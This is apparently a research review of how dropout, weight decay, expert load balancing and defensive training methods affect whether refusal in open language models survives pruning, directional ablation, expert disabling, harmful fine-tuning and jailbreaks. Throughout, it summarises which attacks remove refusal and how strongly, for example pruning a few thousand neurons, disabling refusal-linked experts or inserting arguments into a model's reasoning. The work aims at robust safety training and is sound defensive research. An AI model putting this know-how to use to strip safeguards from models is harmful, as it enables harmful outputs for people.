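| Backup | 10 and 0 | 8 | 0 and 7 | 5 |
| Counterweight | 10 and −7 | 1 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

In both rows, disabling A should lower the refusal margin by 10 points but lowers it by only 3, so self-repair is 7. The backup preserves most of the margin, but in the counterweight row none is left and the model complies, because the counterweight only stopped cancelling A's contribution, which is now gone.

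In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer evidence that much of self-repair consists of counterweights. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the answer. They shifted those neurons' signal in steps, from normal to neutral and then to the signal for the opposite answer, instead of just deleting the neurons.

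Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 responded from the start, in proportion to the change. A backup that switched on only after a large change would have shown no response at first and then a sudden jump. Of those 68, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. These proportions partly reflect how the researchers chose the components, by looking for ones linked to words such as "true" and "false". The base models responded the same way, so the response seems to come from pretraining.

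When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal far enough toward the opposite answer, components that had opposed the original answer began to support it. A counterweight might therefore help a defender against an attacker who adds a signal for complying, even though it does nothing against one who only deletes the signal for refusing. Nobody seems to have checked this for refusal, though *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) lists stronger self-repair as one possible reason why refusal survives directional ablation in some newer models.

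Researchers have also made opposite guesses about how dropout affects self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked self-repair of one attention head during fine-tuning on a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence. Self-repair rose steadily for a while, and the paper suggests that dropout might have helped by creating more backup heads, but does not test this.

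Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied a related effect, in which each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote to the residual stream. They found it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They note that both exceptions have dropout in their design, which may explain the difference. If so, dropout would discourage one kind of counterweight. But two model families are weak evidence, especially since they differ from the other five in many ways besides dropout.

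### Weight decay makes models easier to retrain

The evidence on weight decay is better controlled. Han and colleagues, whose measurements of attention rank came up earlier, compared 38 pretrained models in five groups, with only the weight decay coefficient changing within each group. They pretrained 36 of the models and took the other two from earlier work. They fine-tuned most of these models on twelve tasks to see how well they learned. The table compares the coefficient that gave the lowest pretraining loss with the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets.

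| Model | Pretraining tokens | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 80 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 30 billion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 210 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the best coefficient after fine-tuning was above the usual 0.1. In the last group, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 made the pretraining loss slightly worse, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Even a coefficient of 1.0, with a loss of 2.706, gave better results than 0.1. The advantage held when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning. The last row, where the best value was much lower, probably matters most for released models, because developers usually train small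 models on far more text than the first four rows did.

One of the twelve tasks was refusal. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 300 and 2,000 safety examples, then scored the harmfulness of their replies to 100 malicious prompts. They report that higher weight decay in pretraining helped on this task too. So weight decay seems to make refusal easier to teach, but they didn't try to remove the refusal afterwards.

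Whatever makes refusal easier to teach may also make it easier to remove. Harmful fine-tuning is a new task like any other, so a model that learns new tasks readily should also readily learn to comply with harmful requests. The study gives this some support, since models that learned new tasks better sometimes retained less of what they had known before. However, that test measured general knowledge from pretraining, and refusal learned in a short final stage could be more or less fragile.

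Weight decay could also make refusal harder to remove. If it helps a model learn refusal better, refusal might start with a larger margin, and an attacker would have to change the model more to remove it. My guess is that weight decay still helps the attacker more than the developer, because the developer can reach a given margin by adding safety examples, while the attacker benefits from any trainability that remains. Testing this guess would require fine-tuning the same models a second time.

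Weight decay might also help an attacker who uses directional ablation. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to identify the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. The classifiers were generally more accurate for models with higher weight decay, at every layer. If the same holds for harmful and harmless requests, a direction that separates the two would be easier to find, though removing it might not stop the model from refusing.

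### The experiment that is missing

The closest existing studies changed the pretraining data but not the regularizers. They suggest that pretraining can affect how long refusal lasts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose last stretch of pretraining used either ordinary web text or safety-related text. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. In one comparison, refusal fell during preference optimization by 18.2 percentage points in the web-text model and 10.5 in the safety-text model, averaged over three runs. These losses were a side effect of normal training, not the result of a deliberate attempt to remove refusal.

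*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models to write short reflections on the safety of a text, either only after pretraining or both during and after it. Harmful fine-tuning quickly erased this habit in models that had learned it only after pretraining, but the habit lasted longer in models that had learned it in both stages. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) varied the safety data used to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested how well refusal withstood directional ablation.

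An equivalent experiment on regularizers looks feasible. Han and colleagues pretrained each of their OLMo-2 models on 30 billion tokens in two days, using one machine with eight H100s. Testing a baseline, two higher dropout rates and two higher weight decay coefficients, with three runs of each, would take 30 days on one such machine. Three runs may be too few to detect a small effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* reports a 7.7-point advantage for safety text, with an uncertainty of 3.4 points.

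A fair comparison is hard because dropout and strong weight decay both change how good the base model is, and a weaker model may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful answers overall. The experimenters would need to compare models with similar pretraining loss as well as models with the same training budget. They would also need to match the refusal margin before the attack, or they might attribute the effect of a larger margin to redundancy. Another pair of runs could add dropout only during refusal training, to test whether it matters more when the model is learning to refuse.

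The experimenters would then attack each model with pruning, directional ablation and harmful fine-tuning, each at several strengths. For pruning, they should record what each neuron contributes, then remove neurons both at random and in order of importance, so that they can tell redundant neurons from backups and counterweights. After each attack, they should score harmful content separately from refusal phrases and check general ability. The most informative outcome would be a regularizer that helps against one attack but has no effect on another or makes it more effective. For example, dropout might raise the number of neurons an attacker must prune but leave directional ablation as effective as before.

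## Load balancing and refusal in mixture-of-experts models

No published study appears to have trained the same mixture-of-experts model with different balancing strengths and then tried to remove its refusals. Indirect evidence suggests that a model can use its experts evenly overall and still depend heavily on a few of them to refuse.

### What the balance penalty does to experts

OLMoE is an open model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active per token. In a pretraining trial without the balance penalty, its first-layer router initially sent every token to the same expert. It later began to use a second one, but the rest stayed almost idle. With the penalty, the model reached a lower loss after only a few billion tokens.

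Balancing prevents one or two experts from doing all of a layer's expert work, including whatever that layer contributes to refusal. But as the earlier 64-expert example showed, a few experts can still handle most of a particular kind of text even when overall use is even. The finished OLMoE model had the balancing penalty throughout pretraining, yet one expert in its first layer is active on nearly every token from scientific papers, compared with 12.5% under random routing.

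The penalty shows the same unevenness when measured on one kind of text at a time. With eight experts per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 8. OLMoE's developers measured 9.1 on general web text, 13.9 on computer code and 14.5 on Wikipedia. They didn't measure it on harmful requests, but these are also a narrow kind of text, and probably too rare in pretraining to affect the overall balance.

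Timing also matters because a model learns to refuse after pretraining, when its routing has largely settled. After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, up to about 60% of the router's choices already matched its final ones. The developers then switched off the load-balancing penalty for fine-tuning, when OLMoE learned to refuse, because the model scored better without it.

To make that decision, the developers fine-tuned OLMoE with and without the penalty and scored both versions on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Balancing made almost no difference to how well the model learned when to refuse. The score was 84.8 with the penalty and 84.1 without it after supervised fine-tuning, and 82.1 and 82.6 after preference optimization. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test, but the developers didn't disable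 any experts or attack refusal in any other way, so nobody knows whether balancing makes refusal harder to remove.

### Disabling a few experts

In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for the experts that four chat models depend on to refuse. They recorded how often each expert was active on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks, which were the same requests rewritten to get past refusal. These counts vary with the choice of prompts, so the researchers repeated them on several random samples and kept only the experts that were among the most active in every sample. Because models refuse plain requests much more often than jailbreaks, the researchers treated experts that were highly active on plain requests but not on jailbreaks as candidates for producing refusal.

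The researchers then blocked the router from choosing these candidates, so that it had to send their tokens to other experts.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 |
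| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 |

*SAFEx* reports a 22% drop in Qwen3's refusal rate, but the drop is 22 percentage points, or 23.5% of the original rate.

The main weakness of this experiment is that Lai and colleagues didn't disable random experts for comparison. They used random experts only in a separate test of whether an expert's output could distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The closest thing to a control is a version of the selection without the repeated sampling. It picked 15 experts in Qwen3, and disabling them lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points, so the number of disabled experts can't explain the 22-point fall by itself.

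The 12 experts might still matter for everything the model does rather than for refusal in particular. The selection didn't exclude experts that are also active on harmless requests, and Lai and colleagues note that the models used their experts in similar ways on harmless and plain harmful requests. A good control would disable 12 random experts that process about as many tokens as these 12, then compare refusal and general ability. Choosing from all 6,144 experts would be too weak a test, because many may hardly be active on these prompts.

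Even if the effect is specific to refusal, it is mixed evidence that refusal is concentrated in a few experts. Removing 0.2% of the experts eliminated almost a quarter of all refusals, which suggests strong concentration. But more than three quarters of the refusals survived, perhaps because other experts were already contributing enough or because the experts the router chose as replacements could also produce refusals. The search also ranked experts by how often they were active, which may be a poor guide to how much they contributed, so it could have missed more important ones.

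Some of the surviving refusal may not depend on experts. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the refusal signal didn't match expert routing, which suggests that attention plays a substantial part in refusal. Load balancing doesn't act on attention, or on the shared experts that some models run on every token.

Mixtral is the most interesting of the four models for the question of balance. OLMoE's developers compared it with their own model and found that it used its experts at close to equal rates on every kind of text they tried, including code and scientific papers. They suggested that its experts may hold similar knowledge. Mixtral still lost 19.6 points when two experts were disabled, so near-even use wasn't enough to make those experts dispensable. Disabling one expert is a much larger intervention in Mixtral than in Qwen3, though,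 because each Mixtral layer has only eight experts and disabling one affects about a quarter of the tokens there.

Lai and colleagues also argue that using experts makes refusal more fragile in general. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 percentage points, compared with 27.8 for Qwen3-32B, a dense model (one without separate experts). This comparison is weak because the difference could come from size. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3.3 billion parameters per token, and Qwen3-32B uses about ten times as many.

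Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) also report in *MESA* that safety behavior concentrates in a few experts, and they propose a training method to spread it over more of them. They report that the method defends well on a range of harmful-request benchmarks while keeping the model helpful. This is a more direct way to spread refusal than relying on balanced token counts.

### Safety training can reroute harmful requests

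Safety training itself may concentrate refusal. Suppose a jailbreak works because the router sends it to experts that produce a harmful answer. Training can lower the loss by changing those experts so that they refuse, or by adjusting the router to send the jailbreak to experts that already refuse, leaving the original experts unchanged. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, call the second outcome an alignment shortcut.

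To test for it, they fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks. They then made the fine-tuned model use the original model's expert choices while it processed each prompt, but let it choose its own experts while it wrote the reply. The table shows the share of replies that an AI judge rated harmless. RASA is the researchers' training method, designed to prevent the shortcut.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
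|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original routing removed 51% to 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The rest of the gain remained, so the training must have changed the experts as well.

These figures may overstate how much of the gain came from rerouting. Full fine-tuning adjusts the router and the experts together, so forcing the old routing onto the new experts creates a combination the model was not trained to use. Some of the lost safety could come from that mismatch. RASA keeps routing close to the original, so the same test disturbs its model much less. Testing whether the forced routing also hurts the fully fine-tuned model on harmless tasks would help check this.

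RASA alternates between training selected experts and training the router. It first selects experts that are more active on successful jailbreaks than on plain versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. With the router frozen, it trains only those experts, about 10–15% of the total, to refuse the jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route jailbreaks more like the plain requests. The selected experts, which Liang and colleagues call "safety-critical", are almost the opposite of the candidates in *SAFEx*, which were more active on plain harmful requests than on jailbreaks.

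After RASA training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE gave harmless replies to 98–100% of the jailbreak prompts. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless replies to all of them, up from 4–9%. Training also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded dangerous, from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. The researchers also built an attack that searched for prompts that avoid the retrained experts. It succeeded 12% of the time against OLMoE trained with RASA, compared with 60% after full fine-tuning and 85% against the original model.

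These attacks all work through prompts, but a further experiment shows how RASA's protection might hold up against someone who can change the weights. When Liang and colleagues restored the pre-RASA weights of the selected experts in OLMoE, the share of harmless replies fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. The *SAFEx* experiment lacked this kind of control. The comparison shows that the new refusals depend on a particular minority of experts, so RASA made refusal more robust to jailbreaks but did not build in enough redundancy for it to survive the loss of those experts.

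Load balancing might limit the shortcut if developers kept it on during safety training. Harmful requests are rare in pretraining, but they can make up a large share of a safety-training batch. If they made up 5% of the batch, the same eight experts in an OLMoE layer could process all of them and the load could still be balanced. If they made up half the batch, at least 32 experts would have to share them. This wouldn't guarantee redundancy, but it would stop the router from sending all harmful requests to the same few experts.

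Testing this idea would take relatively little compute because it doesn't require new pretraining. Researchers could take OLMoE's public base model, run the same safety training at several balancing strengths, and then disable experts or restore the original routing. As in the missing pretraining experiment, the models would need to refuse equally well before that last step.

### Running fewer experts

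Companies can make a mixture-of-experts model faster by running only some of the experts that the router selects for each token. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects refusal in nine models. Skipping experts this way damages a model less selectively than disabling experts linked to refusal, because it usually drops the ones the router ranks lowest for each token.

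In their main test, they kept about two thirds of the selected experts and used a jailbreak that forbids the model to apologize or add disclaimers. The attack success rate rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, by 9.5 points in OLMoE and by 6.6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points, so checking only accuracy would have missed the change. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE was no less safe with fewer experts. This fits the idea of a refusal margin, since losing the same amount of margin matters more when a jailbreak has already used up most of it.

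Four other models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed no significant increase under this jailbreak. The difference seems to depend mostly on how a model combines its experts' outputs. Each layer multiplies every selected expert's output by a routing weight and adds up the results. Some models rescale the weights when fewer experts run, to keep the total weight the same. Others don't, so the experts' combined output shrinks. All five models without rescaling became significantly less safe at some level of reduction. Of the four with rescaling, only Qwen3 did, and only when it ran two experts instead of its usual eight. Its accuracy also collapsed at that setting.

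The researchers tested the two effects separately in the three models that had become less safe in the main test. Weakening the experts' combined output without dropping any of them raised the attack success rate in all three. Dropping experts while restoring the original total weight raised it only in Qwen1.5-MoE. The dropped experts in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore seem to have been replaceable as long as the others made up for the lost weight.

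That resembles the earlier split arrangement (2, 2, 2), except that raising the two remaining components to 3 points each would restore refusal. Load balancing has no obvious effect on this weakness, because it doesn't control how strongly the experts contribute to refusal.

The experts' contributions also seem to converge on one direction, consistent with the earlier mathematical point that many neurons can contribute to a single direction. Running fewer experts moved the model's internal state at the end of the prompt along the refusal direction, toward the state for a harmless request. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reversed only this shift, they removed 97% of the increase in harmful replies that arose at the first generated token in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% in OLMoE.

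Most of the damage happened while the model was reading the prompt and starting its reply. The researchers' fix, SafeStart, runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that. It kept the change in attack success rate between −0.6 and +1.3 points in the three models, while preserving at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at small and medium batch sizes. It worked less well against prompts that dictated the reply's opening words or put the harmful task later.

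### GPT-OSS-20B keeps refusing

The best evidence that refusal in a mixture-of-experts model can withstand directional ablation comes from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that uses 4 of 32 experts per token and writes out its reasoning before it replies. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, estimated refusal directions in three ways and tested how removing each one affected the model's responses to harmful requests not used in the estimates.

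Removing the direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and removing the one measured at the last token of the reasoning turned none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but the model produced gibberish instead, so these didn't count as successes. By comparison, removing a single direction ended refusal in two dense models and roughly halved it in a third, Llama-3.1-8B.

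Several things besides the experts could explain this, most plausibly reasoning training. GPT-OSS can reconsider a request over many tokens, so a direction measured at one point may miss much of what leads to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found that the content of the reasoning affects the decision. Inserting an argument into the reasoning that a request was harmless made the model comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests it normally refused, and with 5 of 10 when he repeated the test. Inserting the opposite argument made it refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests. The samples are small, but the results suggest that refusal in this model isn't settled by the time it finishes reading the prompt.

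GPT-OSS also differs from the dense models in size, tokenizer and developer, and OpenAI may have taught it to refuse differently. The partial result in Llama shows that a model doesn't need experts to resist the removal of one direction. GPT-OSS may also have a more effective direction that these three estimates missed, or removing several directions together might work.

Spreading refusal over many components isn't enough to explain GPT-OSS's resistance either. In OLMo-3-7B, one of the two dense models that stopped refusing, Reblitz-Richardson found that it took 67 attention heads to account for 80% of attention's contribution to the refusal direction, yet removing that one direction still ended refusal. If GPT-OSS resists because of its experts, they would have to write along different directions for different requests, or let refusal recover later in the reasoning.

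*SafeStart* doesn't settle whether load balancing makes refusal harder to remove. GPT-OSS kept refusing when it ran three experts per token instead of four, but so did most of the tested models that rescale their routing weights, as GPT-OSS does. A better test would compare reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same mixture-of-experts model. If only the reasoning version withstood directional ablation, the experts would be an unlikely explanation. If both did, showing that load balancing was the cause would still require comparing models trained with different balancing strengths.

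## Safety training with neurons switched off

Dropout is much faster to test in safety training than in pretraining, because a run can take minutes instead of days. In 2026 researchers published three training methods meant to help refusal survive pruning. One of them, distributed safety alignment (DSA), applies dropout while the model learns to refuse, which makes it the most direct test so far of whether dropout protects refusal.

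### How few components refusal depends on

All three methods were motivated by evidence that ordinary safety training leaves refusal dependent on a small part of the model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored every weight in two Llama-2 chat models by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on refusals. The size of this product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They also scored the weights on ordinary instructions, then removed those that mattered only for refusals. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. The paper calls these weights "neurons", but each is a single entry in a weight matrix, and a neuron has thousands of such entries.

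Pruning damaged the model's other abilities more than the accuracy figures suggest. Average accuracy on six tests was 0.58 before pruning and stayed above 0.5 afterward. But guessing would score about 0.375, so a fall to 0.5 would be almost 40% of the way to guessing. When the attacker also used adversarial prompts or unusual sampling settings, removing fewer than 1% of the weights was enough to break refusal. This is consistent with pruning and jailbreaks reducing the same refusal margin.

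Other researchers have looked for whole neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, the source of the 5% figure mentioned earlier, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored most of a model's safety performance by intervening only on that 5% of neurons. Those neurons are therefore enough to produce safe behavior, but others might be too. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025) reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters and are mostly in attention, which DSA does not change.

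A small set also isn't necessarily unique. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with ten different sets of harmful prompts. Across three ways of scoring weights or neurons, 28% to 72% of the components found in at least one search were found in all ten. The range fell to 14% to 37% after they excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests.

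This measure is strict. If ten searches each found the same 50 neurons plus 5 that no other search found, it would be only 0.5, even though any two searches would share 50 of the 60 neurons they found together. Still, the result means an attacker who searches with different prompts may find different neurons, so a defense built around one fixed list could miss some.

Safety training can also change far more neurons than an attacker needs to target. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that preference optimization shifted the activations of most neurons in four models. The neurons most closely linked to toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect. The study covered toxicity, not refusal, but a behavior that depends on many neurons can still be easy to disrupt. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety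 Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that interfering with any one of several neurons could stop most refusals in seven models.

### How DSA trains refusal

DSA, the method in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, starts by ranking the neurons that currently support refusal. For each neuron, it takes the activation *a* and the gradient of the loss *L* on a written refusal:

score = −*a* × ∂*L*/∂*a*

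DSA scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss and reversing the sign, which estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation were zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 scores 0.6, so switching it off should make the refusal less probable. With a gradient of +0.3, the score would be −0.6, which DSA counts as zero. DSA then averages the scores over tokens and prompts. Wei and colleagues ignored the sign, so a weight that opposed refusal could rank as high as one that supported it.

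DSA ranks the neurons of all layers together and keeps the top 8,000 switched off throughout training. In Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 1.5% of roughly 530,000 neurons. It applies 15% dropout to the rest. Switching off the top neurons forces the model to refuse without the ones it usually uses, and the dropout is meant to stop it from relying on a new small group.

The model trains under this damage on two kinds of examples at once:

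total loss = loss on refusals + 0.5 × loss on ordinary answers

The second term discourages the model from refusing everything. Training changes only the weights of the neuron blocks, which are about three quarters of all parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, a run made three passes over 2,000 harmful prompts and took about 15 minutes. Training also used weight decay, but it would shrink a weight by well under 1% over the whole run, so it probably had little effect on the results.

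After training, all the neurons are switched back on. The 8,000 masked neurons produced no output during training, so their weights received no gradient and barely changed. They probably still contribute to refusal much as before. The finished model should therefore have both the original refusal neurons and their replacements, which would give it more redundancy and a larger refusal margin.

### How much pruning the model withstands

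The researchers tested the models on 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT. Their main attack switched off about 3,700 neurons, which they chose separately for each model by comparing activations on safe and unsafe inputs. The table shows how many of the 313 prompts got a harmful answer after the attack. RLHF-Safety is ordinary safety training based on human feedback. SafeNeuron, another of the three methods, does not use dropout.

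| Model | Original | RLHF-Safety | SafeNeuron | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 210 | 131 | 114 | 37 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 273 | 128 | 69 | 3 |

The pruned DSA models still worked and did not refuse everything. After pruning, Qwen2.5-7B answered all the benign test prompts, and its accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, fell only from 62.6% to 61.3%.

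In a second test, the researchers repeatedly found and removed the neurons that currently mattered most, until refusal had fallen by a set amount. The original Qwen2.5-7B reached that point after losing 183 neurons, and the DSA version after losing 8,004, about 44 times as many. In a separate test with repeated rounds of the main attack, the DSA model had lost 10,191 neurons by the third round and still gave harmful answers to only 39 of 313 prompts, so reaching the set amount evidently doesn't mean that the model answers most harmful prompts.

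The figure of 8,004 is almost exactly the number of neurons masked during the model's training. This could be a coincidence, but DSA may protect a model only against about as much damage as it was trained with. Morcos and colleagues similarly found that image networks that had memorized their training data tolerated damage only up to about the dropout rate used in training. Repeating the test on models trained with 3,000 and 15,000 neurons masked would show whether the limit changes with the number of neurons masked.

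A larger margin may also explain part of the result. Before any pruning, DSA raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in XSTest from 76.5% to 99.5%, while refusals of safe prompts rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%. As in the missing pretraining experiment, separating this effect from redundancy would require comparing models with equal margins.

DSA helped much less where it couldn't establish refusal before the attack. Without pruning, the original image-reading model LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 283 of 313 prompts with explicit images, and DSA lowered this to 182. After the main attack, the model with DSA gave 231 unsafe answers, barely fewer than the original model's 243.

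### How much of the protection comes from dropout

Fine-tuning on refusals, without dropout or a mask, provided most of the protection against the main attack. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B in three simpler ways: plain fine-tuning on the same data, fine-tuning with only the mask, and fine-tuning with only dropout. Under the main attack, these versions gave harmful answers to between 21 and 38 prompts, compared with 279 for the original model and 9 for full DSA. Full DSA therefore reduced the number of harmful answers by 270, and plain fine-tuning reduced it by at least 241, or 89% as much.

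Adding dropout to the mask prevented a further 12 to 29 harmful answers (4 to 9 percentage points). The effect of dropout alone is even less certain. Plain fine-tuning and the dropout-only version each produced between 21 and 38 harmful answers, so dropout alone could have prevented up to 17, caused up to 17 or had no effect.

Even the difference between 9 and 21 is only a little more than twice the random error expected from testing on 313 prompts. Training adds more randomness, and the researchers drew their harmful training prompts only once. Showing that dropout reliably adds anything would take several training runs of each version.

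The experiment compared dropout rates of 0, 0.15 and 0.30, and 0.15 did best. Under the variance formula for dropout noise, a rate of 0.30 penalizes concentrated refusal about 2.4 times as strongly as 0.15, which would suggest that 0.30 should do better. Perhaps the heavier noise made refusal harder to learn in such a short run, or left the model less well suited to running with every neuron on. Three rates are too few to locate the best one, which could also differ in other models.

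The number of masked neurons also had a large effect. The next table shows harmful answers out of 313 for Qwen2.5-7B under the main attack and two others. All three attacks removed 3,700 neurons but ranked them differently. The two other attacks used gradients and Wanda, a standard pruning method based on the sizes of weights and activations, respectively.

| Neurons masked in training | Main attack | Gradient ranking | Wanda ranking | Benign prompts answered |
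|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 85 | 168 | 32.5% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 92.5% |
| 8,000 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| 15,000 | 9 | 14 | 31 | 100% |
| 20,000 | 25 | 11 | 18 | 100% |

With only 1,000 neurons masked, the model looked perfectly safe under the main attack, but it answered less than a third of benign prompts. It is unclear why a smaller mask would make the model refuse so much. When the attack pruned neurons by the Wanda ranking instead, the same model gave harmful answers to more than half the prompts, so a good result against one pruning method can be misleading.

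The paper reports results for the simpler versions only under the main attack, which limits what they can show about dropout. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, ordinary safety training allowed 22 harmful answers under the main attack but 305 under the gradient ranking, where DSA allowed only 15. Plain fine-tuning on DSA's data might also fail under the gradient ranking, in which case the mask and dropout would be contributing much more than the main attack suggests.

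### Directional ablation had different effects on two models

DSA protected only one of two models against directional ablation. The table again shows harmful answers out of 313.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 299 | 133 |
| RLHF-Safety | 295 | 55 |
| SafeNeuron | 295 | 113 |
| DSA | 289 | 17 |

The Qwen result fits the mathematical prediction that a behavior can involve many neurons and still depend on one direction. Later layers in the original model already respond to the refusal direction, so replacement neurons can probably restore refusal most easily by writing along that direction too. Dropout does not discourage this.

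The low number for LLaMA is harder to explain. Directional ablation was already much less effective on the original model, producing harmful answers to 42% of prompts, compared with 96% for Qwen. Reblitz-Richardson's result for Llama-3.1-8B was similar. Refusal in these models may depend partly on other directions, which further safety training could strengthen.

Ordinary safety training also lowered the number of harmful answers from LLaMA from 133 to 55, two thirds of the reduction DSA achieved. So a larger refusal margin may matter more here than redundancy. SafeNeuron, which is also meant to spread refusal over more neurons, did worse than ordinary safety training, with 113 harmful answers. The researchers didn't report how plain fine-tuning on DSA's data would have done, so it's unclear whether dropout or the mask caused the further fall from 55 to 17.

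LLaMA-3.2-3B was also trained for five passes over the harmful prompts and Qwen2.5-7B for three, which may have made the LLaMA model's refusal firmer. Directional ablation may also have damaged the LLaMA model enough to make some of its answers useless. The researchers checked general ability after pruning but not after directional ablation.

Giving Qwen five passes would test one of these explanations with little compute. A more informative experiment would measure the refusal direction in both models before and after DSA, then check how much of the new neurons' output lies along the old direction. If most of that output lies along it in Qwen but not in LLaMA, the difference would come from how the replacement neurons write to the residual stream. A developer could then try removing the direction during training, since switching off neurons doesn't force the model to refuse without using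 that direction.

### Freezing the neurons or finding new ones

SafeNeuron takes a milder approach than DSA. As *NeuronGuard* describes it, SafeNeuron identifies safety neurons once, by comparing activations on safe and unsafe inputs, and freezes them during preference optimization, so any further improvement has to come from the other neurons. But the frozen neurons stay switched on, and the model can still use them to refuse. If they already produce a firm refusal, training puts little pressure on the other neurons to learn to replace them.

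This may be why SafeNeuron did better than ordinary safety training under the main attack in most of the models above but usually did much worse than DSA. The comparison probably favors DSA somewhat, because DSA's developers ran SafeNeuron with its published settings and didn't tune it for each model.

Like DSA, NeuronGuard switches neurons off during training, but it keeps updating which ones. Every 200 steps, it trains a linear classifier in each layer to distinguish 750 harmful prompts from 750 benign ones, then selects the 5% of neurons with the largest weights toward "harmful" to switch off. If other neurons begin to encode this distinction, a later update can find them and switch them off too.

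These classifiers find neurons whose activity indicates a harmful prompt, but such neurons may not contribute to refusal, as in the earlier example of neurons A, B and C. DSA's score is a better guide to what supports refusal, though it is also only an estimate.

NeuronGuard trains the model on three safety losses:

- the loss on refusing with every neuron on
- the loss on refusing with the selected neurons off
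- a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions in those two states

The model also learns an ordinary task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. When the safety and task gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other. It doesn't use dropout.

NeuronGuard lowered the success rate of an existing pruning attack from 89% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 83% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 2% in Falcon3-7B. With SafeNeuron, the rates were 22%, 21% and 28%, respectively. These figures are averages over ten random seeds, so they are less affected by chance than DSA's.

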